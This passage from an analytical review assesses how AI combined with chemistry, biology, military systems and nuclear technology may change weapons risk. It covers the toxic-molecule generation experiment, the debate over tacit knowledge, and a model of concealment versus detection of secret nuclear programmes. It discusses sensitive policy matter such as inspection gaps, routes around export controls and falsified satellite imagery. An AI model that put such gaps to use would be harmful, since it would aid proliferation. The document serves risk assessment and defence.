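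In less than six hours, the model produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents and thousands of compounds that appeared to be new. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) reports that the team needed only some programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac computer.

People have drawn very different conclusions from this. Chaudhry and Klein, writing for the Future of Life Institute, treat the output as chemical weapons and suggest that AI may "democratize" the ability to create them. The OPCW advisers describe the output as molecules predicted to be very toxic. They conclude that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore hazardous chemistry and identify potential targets for synthesis.

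The advisers' version is closer to what happened. The experiment produced a list on a computer, and a molecule on that list might turn out to be less toxic than predicted, too unstable to store, or impractical to make. The known agents on the list are some evidence that the model's predictions were sensible for compounds similar to ones chemists had already studied, but much weaker evidence that they were sensible for compounds unlike anything tested.

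There is also a simpler reason to doubt that the experiment put chemical weapons within many more people's reach. Chemists have known about nerve agents since the 1930s, so a shortage of known poisons was never the main obstacle. New compounds would mainly help someone who could already make a known agent but wanted to avoid controls, detectors or established medical treatments. That is a real concern, particularly with states, but it is separate from the spread of chemical weapons to amateurs.

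Other AI tools help with the next step, planning how to make a molecule, by working backwards from the target to simpler ingredients. This method is called retrosynthesis. The advisers judge that these tools can make planning faster and less technically demanding, and they note that some vendors do little or nothing to verify users. A generator and a planner together cover more of the threat chain than either does alone, but someone still has to obtain the ingredients and carry out the plan safely.

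Defenders can use the same tools. The advisers recommend that the OPCW map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, because thousands of them may be similarly lethal but outside current controls. They also want it to search for ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients, so that it can find the gaps in its inspections before anyone else does. The OPCW would have to guard the resulting map carefully, because anyone who stole it would have a list of those gaps. Using AI for detection carries less of this risk, and Vestergaard describes a US Army detector that uses it to recognise chemical agents automatically.

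### Biology with chemistry

Living cells can make molecules that chemists find difficult or expensive to produce. Vestergaard gives the example of vinblastine, a cancer drug that was in short supply during the COVID-19 pandemic. To make the drug, researchers installed in brewer's yeast one of the largest biosynthetic pathways (sequences of reactions inside a cell) yet. Other engineered yeast produces an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to vaccines and is likely to make them cheaper.

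The combination has therefore been shown to work for medicines. Whether someone could use it to make enough toxin for a weapon is conjecture. Vestergaard warns that simple genetic pathways could make it possible to produce very potent molecules, but also says that engineering complex pathways reliably remains a hurdle. The vinblastine work does not settle the question, because a drug company can spend years on one strain of yeast with a large team and good equipment, which a weapon maker might lack.

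The more immediate weakness here is the gap in inspections that Tucker described. Both treaties ban toxin weapons, but a fermentation tank might not be inspected under either. The biological treaty has no inspectorate, and the chemical treaty lists only two toxins by name. AI makes this gap more important because a tool that helps design a protein or a metabolic pathway works the same way whichever treaty covers the product. Governments would only need to agree on which biological plants to declare and visit, since closing the gap requires no new science. Companies that make legitimate products in such plants would have to bear some of the cost.

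### AI with military systems and nuclear command

Whereas the previous combinations might help someone obtain a weapon, military AI could cause a catastrophe with weapons governments already have. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define a global catastrophe as an event or series of connected events that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one in the near term, given their cost and how many anyone could produce. They consider AI combined with nuclear weapons much more likely to do so.

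Conventional forces have long used automation. Navies used torpedoes that steered towards sound in the Second World War, and dozens of countries now protect their ships with guns that can shoot down missiles without a human decision. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used an AI tool to plan its logistics, and the Pentagon's research agency claimed that the tool alone had repaid 30 years of investment in AI. Maas and colleagues expected most near-term uses to be similarly undramatic, such as maintenance, training and supply, partly because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and early systems tend to be brittle.

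Nuclear command and control is the system of people, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The obstacles to catastrophe here are the time leaders have to check a warning and their willingness to doubt it. Maas and colleagues outline six hypothetical scenarios in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons makes escalation more likely. An AI system that analyses satellite images could mistake a military exercise for an attack.

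The effect of AI on attack warning is hard to predict. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and wrongly flags one of them as an attack. If real attacks happen no more than once a century, at least 99% of alarms are false, and officers have good reason to distrust them. Now suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, or one a decade. More than 90% of alarms are still false, but officers may have gone years without seeing one and may have come to trust the system. If their government has also shortened the time for human review because the system is so reliable, each false alarm is more dangerous. Total risk falls if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of officers' skepticism and review time, but nobody has good data on either.

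The usual remedy is to keep a human in the loop by requiring a person to approve important decisions. Vestergaard observes that regulators have said little about when and where in the chain of decisions human intervention matters most. A person who has two minutes to approve a recommendation and no independent way to check it formally meets the requirement but provides little protection.

Accident researchers also disagree about how well organisations can manage such systems. According to normal accident theory, discussed earlier, some failures are unavoidable. The Federation of American Scientists compares it with high-reliability theory, which is based on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. These organisations run hazardous systems with very few disasters because they watch closely for small errors, learn from them and let the people nearest to a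 problem stop work. The Federation doubts that these practices will last where innovation is rapid and competition intense. Its doubt seems reasonable, though nuclear forces are among the more tightly controlled organisations that will use AI.

The evidence for an AI-driven nuclear crisis still consists of scenarios and analogies, so this combination is conjectured. Waiting for a demonstration would be a poor way to handle this risk. AI could also reduce the danger by filtering out false alarms or helping inspectors interpret satellite images, and it might expose or conceal a secret nuclear programme.

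### How organisations choose which combinations to study

The three organisations whose work has shaped much of this discussion approach it differently. Vestergaard, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, starts from technologies. She selects AI, synthetic biology, additive manufacturing and quantum technologies because they are maturing at the same time, converging with one another and open to dual use, then considers how each might affect the four weapon classes. This approach covers subjects that the others give less attention, and it allows for low ratings. She describes the risk from additive manufacturing as generally low for chemical and biological weapons, and sees its most immediate effect in delivery systems such as drones.

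The Future of Life Institute starts with AI and asks which dangers it might amplify. Chaudhry and Klein's analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, and companion work covers nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. Chaudhry and Klein distinguish between the risks of specialised AI systems that design toxic substances and those of general language models that make dangerous information easier to obtain. They do not estimate which type of AI adds more risk.

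The Federation of American Scientists held meetings on AI combined with biology, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military systems. It applies its risk formula to each case and pays particular attention to institutions that might fail. Its list closely resembles that of the Institute, with which it ran the project.

Maas and colleagues rank nuclear AI above autonomous weapons because it could kill more people. Bettelheim and Owens describe a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which more than 100 national security experts ranked biological threats capable of causing a pandemic above chemical attacks. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think the increase has already happened with people who only expect it, which makes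 it weaker evidence about the present risk.

Experts may also choose combinations because other experts have already named them. In *Securing converged technologies*, written for the British government, Dwyer and Brough (2025) asked 20 specialists, mostly in cyber security, which technologies might converge. The specialists relied heavily on published NATO and European Union lists and were often reluctant to suggest anything new. They named 20 types of technology but only nine pairs, five of which included AI, and no groups of three or more.

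The sample was small, and the researchers recruited nearly all of it from their own contacts, so other experts might do better. Still, 20 technologies can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most of those groups are surely harmless or meaningless, but no one in the study had a method for finding the few dangerous ones. Dwyer and Brough recommend a long-term task force from several disciplines. Their specialists also advised concentrating on technologies close to deployment, because many of the security effects first become clear then.

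## Do materials and hands-on skill still stand in the way?

The tests of combined technologies have mostly produced designs, plans and scores. To turn these into a weapon, someone would have to obtain controlled materials and do a lot of careful work by hand. If either is a fixed step, like the one that capped the chance of success in the five-step example, better software will change the outcome very little. Several scholars of past weapons programmes think hands-on skill is such a step for biological weapons. Unlike most people in this debate, they have evidence about people who actually tried to make weapons.

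### What past programmes found difficult

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers about how their work had gone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that a programme may fail even if it has the necessary information and expertise, because success also depends on intangible factors.

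In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the belief that biological weapons are easy to make on a habit of thinking about nuclear weapons. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, so nuclear analysts watch materials and machinery. She says this approach misleads analysts about biological weapons, because biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are fairly easy to buy.

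The Soviet Union's experience suggests that hands-on skill is an obstacle even for experts. It set up an institute called Vector in the 1970s and recruited leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with training from experienced weapons scientists from another institute. Veterans of the American weapons programme told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough, although the programme could recruit from Harvard and MIT.

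The most telling case is the transfer of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that designed it to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* recounts that the factory received extensive written protocols and samples but still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local plant and conditions took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

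So documents alone were not enough, even for well-funded professionals with state support. The case is less informative about the difficulty of doing serious harm on a smaller scale, because the Soviet military wanted a reliable weapon in industrial quantities and a terrorist group might settle for much less. The factory's staff also couldn't get immediate expert answers at any hour, a service that AI companies now roughly provide.

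Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of a group with money but little skill. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, it spent about $10 million over six years on biological weapons and failed at every stage. Almost nobody in the effort had useful training in biology. When such groups fail with one organism, they often switch to another, which makes matters worse because skill with one transfers poorly to the next.

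She thinks secrecy would hurt even a more competent group. To avoid detection, a covert programme divides its work into compartments, so someone stuck on a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. It also promotes people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with trusted ones, and South Africa at one point put a dentist in charge of a weapons facility.

These failures might mean only that the wrong people tried. The podcast's interviewer asked what would happen if the next group had a good manager, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy itself pushes leaders to choose loyalty over competence. That is plausible for a sizeable organisation, but much less so for one trained person or a few close friends, who have little to compartmentalise. A small group would instead have to manage without what she calls communal knowledge, which a team builds together and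 no single member fully possesses.

Former weapons scientists don't always think at first of everything that making a weapon requires. Soon after the anthrax letter attacks in the United States, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know at each one, and by the end he had changed his mind. American veterans did the same. This is a good reason to distrust quick expert opinions, including alarming ones. But listing obstacles makes almost any project look harder, so the second opinion may not be much more reliable than the first.

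### The poliovirus synthesis

In 2002 a laboratory in New York synthesised poliovirus. Kathleen Vogel, who has written about biological weapons programmes with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, studied how the scientists did it. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the study, much of the experiment depended on a seemingly simple preparatory task that students learn in class. Some members of the laboratory were noticeably better at it than others, and even the more skilled members sometimes failed without knowing why.

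A postdoctoral researcher from Belgium spent about a year in New York learning this task from experts. He eventually succeeded, but he couldn't repeat it when he went home. His colleagues suspected some difference in local conditions that nobody had thought to measure.

Another of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples comes from laser research rather than weapons work. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported such high measurements of sapphire's quality that some Western scientists thought they were lying. To take the measurements, the Soviets hung the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting Russian showed a British laboratory that his colleagues had greased the thread with oil from their skin, by running it behind an ear or under the nose. The British scientists then needed about a year to match the Soviet results.

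Both sides of the dispute could cite the sapphire story. The missing secret could be written in one sentence once somebody realised that it mattered. But even knowing it, the British scientists needed a year of practice, and they persisted partly because they had seen for themselves that the result was possible.

### Why states struggle to absorb technology

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, makes a related argument about countries and nuclear weapons in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025). He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users get access to it (diffusion), put it into regular use (adoption) and alter their existing systems to fit it (integration), while other countries try to contain or reverse the effects (stabilisation). Most warnings about new technology concern diffusion. Montgomery thinks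 countries usually run into trouble later, when they lack "absorption capacity", meaning the money, industry, organisational maturity and freedom to experiment needed to use what they have acquired.

His main case is A.Q. Khan, who took plans for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from a European nuclear fuel company to Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. This sped up the spread of nuclear weapons less than might be expected. The plans were incomplete, and the company had already abandoned the design, which Pakistan pursued in place of a simpler one of its own. Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, against an average of two for simpler home-grown programmes. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Libya's centrifuge equipment was still in its delivery crates when it was discovered, because nobody in the country knew how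 to use it.

The evidence is too weak to support Montgomery's conclusion that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. As he says, the countries that seek help are often those least able to use it. They might have been slow anyway, so comparing six years with two cannot separate the effect of the stolen plans from the weakness of the recipient. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. These objections don't undermine the weaker claim that acquiring a technology is very different from using it.

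Montgomery expects AI, 3D printing and remote sensing to have little net effect on proliferation, because they face the same barriers and because governments will respond. In his earlier *Double or Nothing?* (2020), he warned that these technologies might threaten stability if governments left their spread unchecked. The two positions are compatible, but the forecast depends on governments continuing to react in time.

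Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply that Montgomery's historical cases involved specialised hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose commercial product. They argue that most countries will already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. They also expect AI to automate the transfer of tacit knowledge. The drone analogy works well for the adoption of AI but less well for the rest of a nuclear programme, because the hobbyists had practised almost exactly what the army needed, while using a chatbot gives no practice in running an enrichment plant.

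### The 2024 critique and what has changed

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues applied the sceptical argument to AI. They reviewed the public evidence that language models might help people plan a biological attack and that biological design tools might help create something harmful. RAND and OpenAI had each compared people using a language model with people using only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant advantage. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without publishing the full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

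These studies measured information and plans, and they were small enough to miss a modest effect. The more lasting part of the critique was its demand for "whole-chain" analysis. Peppin and colleagues pointed out that information is only an early part of the chain, and that no published empirical study had connected access to a language model with success at the later steps. They also wrote that dismissing AI's potential to add to biological risk "would be irresponsible".

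Peppin and colleagues' description of the technology soon went out of date. They had found design tools unreliable even at familiar tasks, but researchers have since used such tools to design working bacteriophages. They knew of no public experiments on AI that directs automated laboratories, but agents now write code for laboratory robots. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, though substantial expertise and resources remained necessary. By July 2026 Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) was describing AI tools as components of increasingly automated biological workflows.

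The point about physical work has held up better. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina sees the misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed as faster access to knowledge that left users with all the laboratory work still to do. She expects that work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She also says experts have not established how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is bench skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

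### The case that skill is a weaker barrier

Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the sceptics most directly in RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that AI companies' safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may therefore create a false sense of security. Their argument depends on a literal definition of tacit knowledge, under which know-how stops being tacit as soon as someone puts it into words, as a University of Virginia researcher explains in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). Brent and McKelvey break the supposedly tacit part of technical work into separate capabilities, such as choosing between alternatives and working out what went wrong, and argue that AI models can give guidance on each.

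They support this with the case of a Norwegian extremist who had no scientific training but learned enough chemistry, largely online, to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult task in virology and judged the guidance accurate. The Norwegian case shows that technical work does not always require an apprenticeship. But it involved chemicals, which behave more predictably than living things, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this unpredictability is what sets biology apart. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded. The conversations with the models show that they can give the guidance, but not that a beginner could carry it out.

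In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Moulange cites a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Human experts scored 22% in their own specialities, teams of experts about 40%, and the best AI models about 45%. He takes this as evidence that AI has surpassed top virologists on tacit knowledge. By Brent and McKelvey's definition, though, anything a model can write in an answer is no longer tacit. The scores are important because they show that much of what experts know can be written down, but they cannot measure the rest.

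Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that much of the barrier remains, because people learn delicate laboratory procedures through muscle memory and hands-on mentorship. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that a beginner would not notice. Her objection will weaken if models make fewer errors, but Olvera's would hold even if they made none.

Automation might get around the problem of manual skill. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could erode the barriers of tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that machines remove the need for experts. She cites a former student's finding that even the DNA-copying machine, which is very common in laboratories, automates only the temperature changes and leaves people to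 fix the problems it creates. When her interviewer suggested an assistant that could look at a dish of cells and tell whether they were healthy, she did not think a machine could fully capture that kind of knowledge. Of all her claims, this one seems the most likely to be weakened by progress in AI, because AI is good at recognising patterns in images.

A person can also pay for skill by hiring a commercial laboratory, which provides an experienced team and its communal knowledge, so they don't have to build a team themselves. As with cloud laboratories, they run the risk that the provider will notice what the work is for.

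The two sides disagree less about people who already have training than their rhetoric suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that career biologists would have much less to learn than untrained terrorists, and that former weapons scientists could recover old skills even more easily. Moulange thinks the field has concentrated on the wrong threat actors. Trained people are not especially rare. Peppin and colleagues quote estimates of about 30,000 people worldwide with the relevant skills and access to materials, and the starting figure in Righetti's later model is about three times as high. The need for tacit knowledge may be a strong barrier to a novice but offer little reassurance about a biologist who lacks one particular skill and can consult an AI model.

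### What information can and cannot loosen

It helps to take the obstacles one at a time, because better information removes some of them almost entirely and barely touches others.

| Obstacle | What better information can do | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to do next | Remove most of the difficulty | Someone has to recognise bad advice |
| Manual skill | Reduce wasted attempts | Someone has to practise, or find a machine or person that can do the work |
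| Organisation | Help with planning, and perhaps allow a smaller team | People have to trust one another and share what they learn |
| Controlled chemicals and radioactive sources | Reveal gaps in the controls | Someone has to obtain the material |
| Fissile material | Help with design and planning | A state has to build and run an industrial plant, or someone has to steal the material |

Fissile material is the clearest physical limit. Allison and Herzog explain that the final assembly of a nuclear weapon can be done in small or dispersed facilities, whereas making the material usually requires large infrastructure or gives off detectable emissions. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on the material, both as a constraint and as a warning sign. Allison and Herzog worry that AI combined with 3D printing could help countries make parts for the plants that produce the material and avoid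 trade controls. That would loosen the limit, but countries would still need printers and metals, which text can't replace.

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, a nuclear programme has to overcome two barriers, material and expertise, while a biological one faces only expertise. If expertise is a weaker barrier than she thinks, there is much less to stop a biological programme than a nuclear one.

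### What would change each side's mind

The sceptics' view implies that AI models will keep improving on written tests while beginners continue to fail at the bench, and that success will depend mainly on earlier practice and working alongside experts. If people without training or a mentor used AI to complete a whole sequence of difficult procedures on a harmless organism nearly as often as trained staff do, that would be strong evidence against this view. Researchers have begun laboratory trials with novices that could detect this. A cheaper test would repeat the Belgian researcher's experience with a harmless but unreliable procedure. If laboratories that had never met could reproduce one another's results from AI guidance alone, local know-how would matter less than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes.

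Brent and McKelvey's view implies that practical performance will improve as models get better at explaining and troubleshooting. They would have to reconsider if large trials with current models kept finding no improvement in lab work while scores on written tests rose. Novices who fail because they chose the wrong next step might do better with a better model, but if they knew exactly what to do and still couldn't do it, their failure would be evidence for the sceptics.

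Montgomery's forecast is harder to test, because nuclear programmes are few, slow and secret. If a country with weak industry went from imported designs to reliable production of its own much faster than earlier programmes did, that would be strong evidence against him, especially if other governments had tried to stop it. Several more decades without a new nuclear state would fit his argument, but would also fit the simpler explanation that few governments want the weapons.

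The rarity of biological attacks has a similar weakness as evidence. They may be rare because they are very difficult or because hardly anyone attempts them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes watching scientists who already use AI in their experiments and recording what it helps them do, where it fails and how they get past the problems. This would reveal little about novices, but it would cover the trained people whom both sides expect to benefit most.

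## Can the detection of secret nuclear programmes keep up?

A country that secretly builds an enrichment plant must then keep it hidden from other governments. Allison and Herzog ask whether hiding a programme will get easier as AI, 3D printing and simulation software reduce the people, imports and tests it needs. Monitoring is improving too, so they treat the problem as a race and build a small mathematical model of it.

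The model starts from three strategies that the political scientist Vipin Narang described. A country can hedge by building up civilian capability and putting off a decision on weapons, hide by working in secret, or sprint by racing openly for a bomb. Hiding becomes more attractive as the chance of getting caught falls, and the model tracks that chance.

### How the model works

The model has two scores in arbitrary units. *P* stands for how well a country can conceal a programme, and *D* for how well the rest of the world can detect one. The gap between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

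RAI = *P* − *D*

In 2025, the starting year, *P* is 20 and *D* is 50, so the index is −30. Negative values favour the detectors.

*P* follows a logistic curve, which rises fast and then flattens towards a ceiling, here set at 120. After *t* years, with growth rate *g*,

*P* = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)).

Allison and Herzog make this curve smooth because commercial demand improves the technologies continuously. *D* rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, gained wider powers after the world learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a large secret programme. In the ordinary case, *D* gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog count routine high-resolution satellite imagery among past upgrades of about that size.

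The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The 0.1 sets the minimum chance of detection at 10%, however good concealment becomes. When the detection and concealment scores are equal, the chance is 55%. It rises to 89% if detection leads by 5 points and falls to 21% if concealment leads by 5.

Finally, the model needs a rate of attempts. The basic rate is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years across the whole world. In some versions more countries try when hiding looks safe, and the yearly rate becomes

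0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))].

This rate rises fastest as the gap passes 40, and levels off at 0.2. The expected number of undetected attempts is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, summed over ten years.

### The slow case, step by step

In the slowest scenario, *g* is 0.23, so concealment initially doubles about every three years. *P* reaches 34 after three years and 53 after six, while *D* has risen from 50 to 55. Concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years, when *P* reaches 55. The upgrade in year 7 brings *D* to 59, but by then *P* is 60, and it reaches 80 by year 10.

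The expected number of undetected attempts over the decade is 0.17. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16%.

A short calculation shows where 0.17 comes from. Around the crossover, *P* gains about 7 points a year, so the chance of detection falls from 89% to 21% in roughly 18 months. Before that, detectors catch nearly every attempt, and afterwards nine in ten escape. The total is therefore close to 0.05 × 0.9 × the number of years left after concealment overtakes detection. With 3.7 years left, that is 0.17.

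### Faster AI and better detection

In the other two scenarios, concealment improves faster. It doubles every 25 months under "disruptive AI", the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and every seven months under "transformative AI", as some AI capabilities have. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot" in detection, which adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes the detection curve steeper.

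| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Extra detection | States respond to the opportunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

*Expected undetected attempts in ten years.*

Most of the results in this table depend on when concealment overtakes detection. With ordinary detection, this happens after 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years in the three scenarios. With extra detection, it happens after 10.3, 7.2 and 1.4 years. In the fastest scenario, two of the three upgrades come too late, since by year 3 concealment is at 105 and the upgraded detectors are at 72.

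If states also respond to the opportunity, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenario is 1.44, with a 76% chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog conclude that spending on detectors would then achieve less than export controls, limits on releasing AI models, or efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

The near-zero risk in the slow scenario is less reassuring than it looks. The article gives the crossover date with extra detection as infinite, but according to the equations it falls about four months after the ten-year window closes. The extra detection delays the crossover by four years, which is well worth having, but it does not keep detection ahead permanently.

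Detection cannot stay ahead permanently in any of the scenarios, because the ceiling on concealment is 120 and *D* never rises above 82. Allison and Herzog tried ceilings from 100 to 140, all above the level the best detectors reach. A ceiling of 80 would have kept the upgraded detectors ahead forever, and nothing in the evidence rules it out. Allison and Herzog describe the ceiling as a stand-in for limits on materials, so it should depend on how visible a plant remains when its designers have unlimited help, which nobody has measured.

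### Checking the equations

The article has a misprint in equation 2, its first version of the detection curve. The sign is the opposite of the one in equation 5, the later version with the floor, so equation 2 as printed makes detection more likely as concealment improves. Equation 5 matches the text and comes close to the published results, so the error does not affect the conclusions.

The slope of the curve matters more. Allison and Herzog say they chose 0.4 to match the IAEA's target of a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of material. But with that slope and no floor, a 90% chance corresponds to a gap of about −5.5. The model starts at −30, where fewer than one attempt in 100,000 would escape detection. That is hard to believe, given that the same system largely missed Iraq's programme. The target also concerns material at sites that inspectors know about,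 so it is a poor guide to their chance of detecting a secret plant.

A slope of about 0.07 would give 90% detection at the starting gap. The slow scenario would still produce about 0.18 undetected attempts, because a few would escape early on and detectors would catch more of the later ones. But if the curve for the moonshot's extra detection were steepened in the same proportion, about 0.05 undetected attempts would remain instead of 0.003, so the moonshot would cut the risk by around 70% rather than 98%.

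The base rate of attempts is also a judgement. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced countries each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, or about 0.05 attempts a year in total. They compare this with the four clandestine efforts that have come to light since 1991. Two of those began before that year, and leaving them out gives 0.06 a year, close to the assumed rate. This count can include only programmes that somebody discovered.

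Allison and Herzog varied six parameters one at a time and found that the detection floor and the boost from opportunism mattered most, while the slopes made little difference. Raising the maximum boost from a twofold to a sixfold increase in the attempt rate more than doubled the ten-year risk. They report this for all three growth rates, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that opportunism adds nothing in the slow scenario.

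Some other published figures do not follow from the printed equations:

- The article says that the attempt rate doubles at a gap of about 45. The formula doubles it at about 33.
- It says that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. The share of attempts that escape can fall only from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%. The article's own wider test, in which lowering the floor from 25% to 5% raises the risk by about a quarter, agrees with the formula.
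- With opportunism, the equations give about 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 undetected attempts, compared with the published 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44.

These discrepancies don't change the order of the scenarios, but they are a good reason not to quote the second decimal place. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic for organising the problem, not a predictive tool. They also acknowledge that real decisions to seek a bomb depend on alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, which the model reduces to a single rate.

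### Does better AI mean better hiding?

The model's least supported assumption is that concealment improves as fast as AI does. The model applies the seven-month doubling time for AI capabilities directly to a country's ability to hide a nuclear programme. But an AI system that is twice as good at physics does not halve the size of a plant or stop its staff from talking. If AI did set the pace of concealment, the slow scenario would be out of date, because it assumed language models would stall at the level of a capable graduate student, which they have already passed.

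AI could still help a secret programme by reducing the number of specialists it has to recruit, and simulations can replace some tests that outsiders might observe. Vestergaard warns that AI could also help falsify the data that inspectors rely on, or corrupt the datasets used to train their software. She reports that AI already monitors and adjusts equipment in civilian enrichment, although systems that discover new methods for themselves had few industrial uses in the nuclear field in 2025. Experts at a January 2025 workshop, summarised in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, also thought AI might be used in enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive stages of producing nuclear material.

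3D printing could help secret programmes avoid trade controls and detection. Governments often learn of a secret programme from what it tries to buy abroad, but a part printed at home from a digital file never crosses a border. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) warned that the technology could let illicit networks defeat export controls over the following decade. The Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation, called the risks "mostly theoretical" and thought export control bodies were ahead of the problem.

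According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the main concern is printed parts for enrichment plants and missiles, more than access to weapons technology itself. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also regards printed parts for uranium production as a possible new capability. But it points out that many states interested in a secret programme already have substantial industry, so printing may offer them no advantage. An enrichment plant also needs thousands of identical parts, which conventional factories are good at making. Printers are usually better suited to small numbers of complicated parts.

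Controls have been catching up unevenly. Vestergaard found that the international regimes covered 3D printing mainly where it overlapped with other controlled equipment, such as powerful lasers. In 2024 the United States introduced interim controls specifically on metal printing, as the trade site 3DPrint.com reported in *US Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Metal Additive Manufacturing*. In February 2026 the United Nations' disarmament research institute was still gathering experts to discuss what policies might be needed (UNIDIR, 2026). Digital design files are the hardest part to control, because anyone can send them abroad without shipping anything.

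### What AI does for inspectors

Allison and Herzog expect detection to lag partly because governments pay for specialised detectors, while companies pay for the technologies that make concealment easier. This difference is smaller for AI than for earlier technologies because inspectors can also buy commercial models and satellite images.

The clearest gain so far is in watching known sites. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes software that flags moments in surveillance footage when something relevant may have happened. In one six-month period, it cut the number of events needing close manual review from 700 to 11. Inspectors train the software themselves and keep control of the outcome. The Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters, but gives no figure for missed events. The 98% reduction saves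 inspectors work, but it raises the chance of detection only if they use the saved time well.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, describe software that compares satellite images taken at different times and tools that rank scientific papers by their relevance to nuclear work. Such software learns from labelled examples, and there are few known examples of secret nuclear sites. Countries may also take different routes to a weapon from those used before. Suppose a program scans a million industrial sites, one of which hides a secret plant, and wrongly flags one ordinary site in a thousand. Analysts would have about 1,000 false leads to check, and the real plant might not be among the sites flagged.

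AI can forge evidence as well. Parada and colleagues warn that a country could fake satellite images to hide its own activities or incriminate a rival. Altering images to hide sites is an old practice. A Swedish state agency once edited aerial photographs to replace a government headquarters with fields and trees. AI can also look for signs of tampering. Vestergaard suggests using shared digital ledgers to record who has handled surveillance video or other data.

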